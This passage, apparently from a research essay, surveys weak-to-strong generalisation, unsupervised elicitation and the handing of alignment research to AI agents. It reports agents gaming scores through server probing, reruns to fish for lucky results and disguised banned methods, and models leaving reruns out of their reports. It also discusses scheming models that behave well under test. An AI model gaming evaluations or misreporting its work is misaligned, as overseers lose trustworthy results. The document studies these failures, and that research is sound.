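If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 76% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 16 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.8. By Leike's definition, the missing four points are an alignment problem, because the model could have scored them. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. PGR doesn't show how wide the gap between supervisor and ceiling was. A student that reaches 79.6% with a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80% also has a PGR of 0.8, though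 it gained only 1.6 points.

### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a review is positive, and on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. They also trained reward models on people's preferences between ChatGPT responses.

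| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging confidence, which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the student was only a little stronger | Going through models of intermediate size |
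| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training first on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case, even though nobody had trained them to do so. The results were worst on predicting human preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models. None of their methods for improving the results worked on every task.

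On language tasks, the most helpful change was to reward the student for being confident in its own answer. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement false and the student gives it a 90% chance of being true. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", while the extra reward pushes it towards "true". Chess results improved when a small model trained a somewhat larger one, which then labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. This method did little for the language tasks and nothing for predicting human preferences.

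With unlimited data, a student that learned its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every error and have a PGR of 0. The experiments showed signs of this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on human preferences often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR on preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the right answers.

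Later work explains this pattern in more detail. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons not to train the student for too long, and *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) finds that the student's performance drifts towards the supervisor's unless the training is constrained. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) improved both the labels and the choice of questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models in mathematics. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of snapshots of language models and found that students begin to outdo their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and then fairly abruptly. This fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has.

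Burns and colleagues say their experiment may be easier than the real problem in two main ways. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human text. The students had no such practice at predicting a small model's outputs, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. People may also make different kinds of errors than small models do.

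The other difference is that the students had probably read human answers to questions like those in the tests. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. To examine this, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The students still became much more accurate than AlexNet, which is encouraging, though people recognise objects easily.

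### Nine Claude agents on one problem

A computer can calculate PGR, so AI agents can try to raise it without a person judging each idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 did this. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The agents worked mainly on predicting which chat responses people prefer, the task on which students had learned least in 2023. The researchers reserved two other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, to test whether the agents' methods worked on them too.

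Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour. The comparison favours the agents, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in only 112 hours, though hiring more people would also have cost more.

Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. A server returned the PGR of any predictions an agent submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal activity. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human PGR. The agents did worse when given a fixed workflow.

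Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples about which the supervisor was most confident, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. A more elaborate one, which scored 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which of two responses is better. Use several wordings and present the responses in both orders.
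2. For each pair, note how confident the supervisor and the student are, how much the student's answer varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these facts to estimate how often the supervisor errs on pairs of that kind.
4. Combine the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion to get a probability that each response is better.
5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its improved opinions to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and repeat once.

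Suppose the student gives response A a 30% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses A. On pairs like this one, the method estimates that the supervisor chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%

The student therefore learns from a 46% probability that A is better, whereas ordinary training would have treated A as the correct answer. If the supervisor chose A equally often in both cases, its label would carry no information and the probability would stay at 30%.

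### Where the agents' methods failed

The agents' best method also succeeded on the two tasks they had not worked on, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The researchers could adjust its settings for the new tasks but not change its steps. Another method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor in programming. That method relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate in programming than in mathematics.

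The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one described above, which scored 0.78, so the test did not cover the method that scored 0.97. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers only let it answer with a single letter, without reasoning.

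The agents also cheated in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had collected programs from several AI models so that a single model's style wouldn't give the answer away, but an agent learned to group the programs by the model that wrote them and found which models wrote correct programs more often.

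Agents also exploited the scoring server. They could find the right answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose, and they did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Agents trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions prevented this only when agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

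Anthropic says it detected these hacks and disqualified the results. But even a legitimate method scores higher when its inventor can check it against the test without limit, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 on new tasks are better evidence that the agents found a real improvement. Testing on unfamiliar questions of the same kind would not have been enough, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and programming worked on those too.

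### Labels that a model finds consistent

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same confident verdict when the two responses were swapped. This requires no correct labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) do without a supervisor's labels altogether, an approach they call unsupervised elicitation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that is consistent according to the model itself.

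A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and loses points for contradictions:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all other labels) − number of contradictions

Here α sets how much predictability counts. One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Labelling all four claims true would be contradictory. Labelling only the claims that favour honesty and correct code as true is consistent, and a model that understands harmlessness can predict one of these labels from the other. The opposite labels are also consistent, but the model gives them a lower probability.

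There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most likely and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The model then trains on the finished labels.

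| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with labels from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1%, correct labels |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0%, correct labels |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5%, correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5%, labels from people |

The blog task is especially relevant because language models are much better at it than people. Given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human judges correctly identified the man's post 60% of the time. If we treat these judges as the weak supervisor, the model's own labels closed about 96% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and the ceiling. Showing the model examples that people had labelled didn't bring out its full ability.

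Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a reward model on such labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. A more capable model's reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products. The first assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

The method can only find a distinction that already stands out to the model. The researchers supposed that someone prefers poems about the sun and asked the model to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because this taste can't be inferred from poetry in general. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that people therefore still have to describe the task or write the principles a model should follow. The method also can't handle long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples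 at once.

### When something else stands out more than truth

Labels can be consistent and still track the wrong property. For example, a model asked to mark political statements as true or false could mark everything from one party as true. Those labels would be easy to predict and might not contradict each other. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods make this kind of mistake. They also tested methods that learn from easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder questions.

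The researchers first added a distraction to math problems by mentioning that a character agreed with one of the solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, so the harm depended on how salient the distraction was to the model. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

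In another test, the methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after seeing almost only safe examples. A company monitoring its own AI agents might face the same problem. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one; guessing would score 50%. When 99% or more of the examples were safe, only one method scored above 75%. It had learned from easy number comparisons, and it scored 87% with a large model but only 67% with a smaller one.

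The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but all the methods were about as confident about one as the other. One method, which repeatedly showed the model its own earlier labels, ended up marking every liberal opinion correct.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to solve these problems by combining several detectors or adding easy questions with known answers. Both helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably. They didn't test weak-to-strong training itself, and they replaced internal coherence maximisation with a simpler method that had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is also artificial. But they could see the failures only because they had the right answers, which a developer who needs these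 methods wouldn't have.

### Learning the truth or the supervisor's opinion

The main worry about weak supervision is that a strong model will learn to predict what its supervisor would say. In the example of the company, judges who prefer polished answers approve at least 30 wrong answers out of every 100 polished ones. A model that predicts the judges can match all of these labels, while a model that tracks the truth will disagree with the wrong ones. Ordinary training therefore favours predicting the judges, unless pretraining has made the truth much easier for the model to learn.

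A student that only predicted its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, so a high PGR is evidence that the student has done more than that. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 76%, they must disagree on at least 16% of the questions, and the student must be right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. Interpreting PGR this way assumes that the student got those answers from its own knowledge of the task, not from leaked test answers or a shortcut in the data.

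Good results are stronger evidence when the student could easily have learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students do better when those mistakes are hard to imitate. A half-billion-parameter model's mistakes may have almost no pattern for a larger model to learn, whereas human mistakes often follow patterns that are common in the training text. A good test would use supervisors who all favour polished answers, or who all believe in the aether, and a student whose training text contained many examples of the same bias or belief. A PGR of 0.8 in that test would be much stronger evidence than a PGR of 0.97 with a small Qwen model as supervisor.

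Even then, the average doesn't show whether the student's errors are the ones that matter. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which the supervisor gets 600 right, the student 760 and the ceiling model 800. The student's PGR is 0.8. Its 240 errors may include all 20 questions about whether an AI system is deceiving its users, which human judges always get wrong. If the student answered those 20 correctly and made 20 more random mistakes elsewhere, its PGR would be the same.

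Researchers also can't calculate PGR on work that nobody can judge, because both the student's score and the ceiling depend on right answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that directly measuring whether a skill has carried over to a task requires being able to judge that task. Their example is training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the training will be no better than the tests. They also expect AI agents to invent their own measures of alignment eventually, and any flaw in such a measure would spread to all the work that tries to improve it.

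A scheming student would make the result even harder to interpret. Many of the methods above work by trusting the student where it disagrees with the supervisor, which makes sense if its opinions are honest. A scheming model could answer test questions honestly but be dishonest on real work. Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggests testing for this by letting a second team tamper with the student so that it works against the method. He doubts that anyone could be very confident in weak-to-strong methods for scheming models, though he doesn't think this rules them out. A commenter on the post expects that no such method could pass the test, but that some forms of AI-assisted judging could.

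Ansh's test may be too harsh. Some methods read the student's internal activity, so the second team would need to be able to alter that activity at will, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do. But PGR on a cooperative student only measures how well a method recovers knowledge the student isn't hiding, as in the easier cases with password-locked models, so it doesn't address the question.

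### Combining weak supervision with better judging

Weak-to-strong training can be combined with AI-assisted judging, which can improve the labels and so leave the student fewer errors to overcome. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on Leike's blog, describes the goal as training a model on questions people can answer so that it also tells the truth about those they can't. Criticism or debate could help people answer more questions.

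Ansh proposes two ways to do it. In the first, a person compares two responses after reading a model's critiques of both and records how confident they are. A reward model then learns only from the confident choices, or from all of them with the extra reward for confidence that Burns and colleagues used. In the second, a person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns from the combined answer. Adding random errors to these answers might discourage the stronger model from imitating the person and the weaker copies.

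One such combination was among the four methods that the two researchers tuned before the agents began. It trained the student to write critiques that helped its supervisor, and it reached a PGR no higher than 0.23. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested the reverse, with a weaker model criticising a stronger one's answers and the stronger model revising them. This helped even on competition mathematics, where the weaker model solved 40% of the problems alone and the stronger one about 72%. Poor critiques helped less. A weak supervisor may therefore be able to point out something useful without knowing the right answer, though in mathematics the stronger model can check an objection for itself.

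Combining methods helps most if they fail in different ways. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and internal coherence maximisation both make a model's answers more consistent with one another, and that this works when what the model learned in pretraining is a good guide to the task. For a model trained only on the physics of 1880, the aether would be consistent with nearly everything it knew, so its own labels would favour the aether, and two copies of it might not dispute it in a debate. An experiment like Michelson and Morley's would do more to correct the error than another method that relies on the model's beliefs.

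Ansh suggests training on subjects that are as hard as the intended work but easier to judge, such as the design of secure cryptography, instead of on easy questions from the same subject as that work. His intuition is that a model would carry its skill from one hard subject to another more easily than from easy questions to hard ones. He admits that a scheming model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only on the one that people can judge.

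Bowkis and colleagues suggest using AI-assisted judging to check whether a skill has carried over. Suppose a company trains a model on tasks that are easy to judge and wants to know how well it answers 10,000 hard questions. Debating every answer might be too expensive, but the company could debate a random 200. If the debates gave the right verdicts, the company could estimate the model's accuracy to within about seven percentage points. If the judges were wrong about the same questions as the model, the company would overestimate the model's accuracy, even if it debated all 10,000 answers.

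## Can overseeing AI be handed over to AI?

Debate, criticism and weak-to-strong training all need much more research before anyone could rely on them to supervise superhuman work, and people may be too slow to finish that research in time. Bowkis and colleagues say a leading proposal is to let AI agents do more of the alignment research as they become more capable. That research includes inventing and testing oversight methods, so the agents would help design the checks on their successors.

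Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on the alternatives. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, he expects they won't have enough time.

### The bootstrapping plan

In the version that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, each generation of agents helps to align the next:

1. People satisfy themselves that a first model, Agent 0, is not scheming.
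2. Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align a more capable model, Agent 1, and test the results.
3. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, including on the research for Agent 2.

People do a smaller share of the alignment research for each new agent. The hope is that if each agent is only a little more capable than the one before, the existing agents can do the extra research needed to align it.

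Leike argued for a plan of this kind in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trust it to do that research well. People could still read and understand the model's work, because alignment research is their own field. Leike argues that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with human-level ability can too.

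He thought such a model was close. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and running standard experiments mostly by itself. Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude models had also passed the interview the team uses to test job candidates' research ideas.

The weakness is that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, and Leike admits that his team had made little progress on such tasks. He suggests turning parts of the work into measurable problems, for example by scoring weak-to-strong methods with PGR. He also suggests training models on examples of good research taste, letting them try many ideas and keeping the best, and having them replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose lucky results, but not a faulty assumption shared by every copy of a model.

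Leike also mentions that Claude was by then doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what other models had done. His plan depends on people being able to check the research, but that ability only protects against problems if people actually use it.

### Agents that repair known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an experiment on a measurable part of alignment research. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. They had to improve results on several safety tests at once without making the model less capable, whereas the nine agents in Anthropic's earlier study had to raise a single score.

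Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. As with PGR, the program calculated the share of a gap that each method closed, in this case the gap between the model's old score on a test and a perfect score. It combined these shares using the geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scores 0, instead of the 60% that an ordinary average would give. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following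 instructions.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by demographic group | 60% |
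| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in nearly all the automated audits.

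Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, and Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison is uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' figure is the best of more than 150 attempts. In a fairer test of human guidance, some agents started from a researcher's idea and others chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well.

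The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a banned method. None of this affected the reported results. Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because catching it depended on Opus 4.8 still tending to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Future models may not do so.

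Another part of the study came closer to bootstrapping, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

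This is encouraging, but the two models are close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's own training has to cover much more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

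The agents had reliable feedback throughout because people had already identified the failures and built tests for them. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no score to improve. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Agents that have to find their own approach

Agents did much worse in 2026 when they had to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing it.

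After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, much like most of the cheats in Anthropic's study. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

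Newer models that had probably read the paper in training did better but still did not match it. So part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea, not only coming up with one.

That test had a score, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used questions that had none. The researchers gave agents built on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, and the papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

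The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. AI criticism was of some use, but the agents could not use it to improve their research.

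Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The successful agents in Anthropic's study also used Opus 4.8. They received a score after every half-hour of training, and small improvements added up. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked the model to decide for itself which evidence would settle a question and when to start again. It may have lacked the judgement to do this, or it may have had the judgement but never been trained to use it in research. Two rejected papers cannot show which explanation is right.

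Newer models may do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in the same month it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

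### Convincing assessments that are wrong

The two rejected papers did little harm because experts could easily see that they were poor. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about agents good enough to produce research in which nobody finds a fault. They set aside sabotage by the agents, and also the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, since people would then know they had failed. They argue that honest agents could still produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

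This is partly because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and their judgement of what the results imply about the real case may be systematically wrong.

Science often recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed in the aether for decades, and the mistake didn't do much harm. But a company that wrongly concludes that its next model is safe will start using it, and the first sign of the mistake may be a disaster.

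Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes in alignment research to be harder to find than people's. As in the earlier example of crashes and wrong results, training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can review carefully, and some of it may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

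Even if every study is as reliable as it appears to be, people may combine the studies wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one sound paper would be enough to expose a scheming model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

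If all ten rest on the same assumption and are wrong exactly when it is false, the chance is 1 in 10. The papers could look the same in both cases.

Even a much weaker connection would matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the papers share a false assumption, and their other errors are independent. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 2%, which is 200 million times what it would be if all their errors were independent. Adding 90 more papers that rest on the same assumption would not reduce that chance.

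Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Less obvious ones can come from agents sharing weights and training data, human reviewers sharing biases, or a whole field sharing a theory of how models behave. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

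An assessment based on a few key papers would be easier to check, but if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had captured. People could read these few studies carefully, but if the original research shared a false assumption, the new studies could reproduce its conclusions perfectly and still be wrong.

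There is evidence that AI systems share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that the mistakes of language models become more alike as the models become more capable. Suppose an agent and its AI reviewer are each wrong about 10 questions in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong about only one question on average. If they are wrong about the same ten, the reviewer catches none of the agent's errors. The paper also finds that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. In one of its experiments, Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of more than 30 models.

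Anthropic's agents also tended to propose similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposed methods used the same published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. This did no harm where tests could show whether the technique worked, but without such tests, the agents' agreement might have looked like independent support for it.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised the problem with Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau argued that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose this protection. He also thought that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people cannot pick out the fuzzy parts and check only those.

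Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, so they can notice shared errors and tell the agents to avoid them. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much, but he calls performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

Pfau also worried that human examples will be a poor guide once models work beyond human ability. Leike answered that an automated researcher at human level doesn't have to go far beyond what people do, so developers can train it on data from human alignment researchers. It would then be the automated researcher's job to work out how to go much further.

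Leike's reply deals with errors that people notice when they read the results, but not with assumptions that people share with the agents. Pfau also doubts that the period Leike describes can be both fast and well supervised. An agent that does many papers' worth of work in a week may come to judge which ideas are promising in ways it cannot put into words. People would then have to follow its judgement without understanding it, or give up much of the speed.

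### How many steps should a chain of overseers have?

Bootstrapping replaces one large gap between overseer and system with several small ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) work out when this should help. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and give each player a chess-style rating. The rating rises with the player's general ability only within a certain range, because below it the player is too weak for the game and above it extra ability no longer helps. They applied this model to four games, including debate, and in each found a rule that approximately predicts performance from general ability.

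They then consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer at the next step. Some invented numbers show why the length of the chain matters. Suppose people trust a model and want to oversee one that is 400 points stronger. Suppose also that catching a deception is easier than carrying one out, which is worth 300 points to the overseer at every step. The usual formula for chess ratings then gives these chances:

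| Number of equal steps | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Each smaller step is safer, but every extra step adds another chance to fail, so two steps are best in this example. A failure is hard to undo, because a model that has deceived its overseer becomes the next overseer. Without the 300-point advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Like debate, a chain therefore depends on lies being easier to expose than to tell convincingly.

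The table assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Shared errors would raise the chance of success here, because every step in the chain must succeed. They had the opposite effect on the ten papers, where one sound paper was enough. If four steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 76% instead of 33%. But even in this best case, the chain would have a 24% chance of failing, and no overseer further along it would notice the failure.

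### Checking the work and checking how it came about

People would still have a part in such a chain as long as they can judge some of the work. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Until then, AI could do all the research while people evaluate it and step in when they find a problem.

He describes two ways to evaluate a piece of work, such as a new textbook on string theory. Output-focused evaluation means examining the textbook itself. Process-focused evaluation means examining how it was produced, for example who wrote it and whether they had reason to be careful. People usually combine the two. When researchers read a colleague's paper, they generally have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do good research. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they need to check its output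 more strictly.

For AI, process-focused evaluation means finding out how far good behaviour on work that people can judge carries over to work that they cannot. Researchers can study this through experiments or by looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity. A scheming model could make the experiments misleading by behaving well whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

How well people can evaluate the output depends on the kind of research. Evaluation is easiest where success is measured by a number, such as a score for reward hacking. Experimental science is harder to evaluate, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record there because they can test an interpretation with further experiments. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can only think and argue and never get to see the answer. A safety assessment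 is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to decide what many different results mean together.

Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. The 2026 tests give this some support. Agents did well where success was measured by a number, and experts easily recognised poor experimental research. But those papers were clearly bad, and better ones will be harder to review. Reviewers at machine learning conferences already find this difficult. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major conference had two committees review the same papers. The results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

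These checks also take attention, which is becoming scarce. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of AI work may overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They also measured how people review code in public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other code. Cleaner code could explain part of the drop, and review in public projects may differ from review at the leading companies. Still, the figures are consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up.

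Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose an experiment or a change to a system, study it, and then question the team at short notice for up to about 90 minutes, as in the oral defence of a thesis. The team may not use AI to work out its answers. At least one member must be able to explain each important part of the design, code and process, and the team must also know the main results. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field knows.

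If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has made up the gap. Repeated failures can cost the team its permission to release anything. The audits are meant to find a general loss of understanding, so they don't have to cover everything. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

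If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

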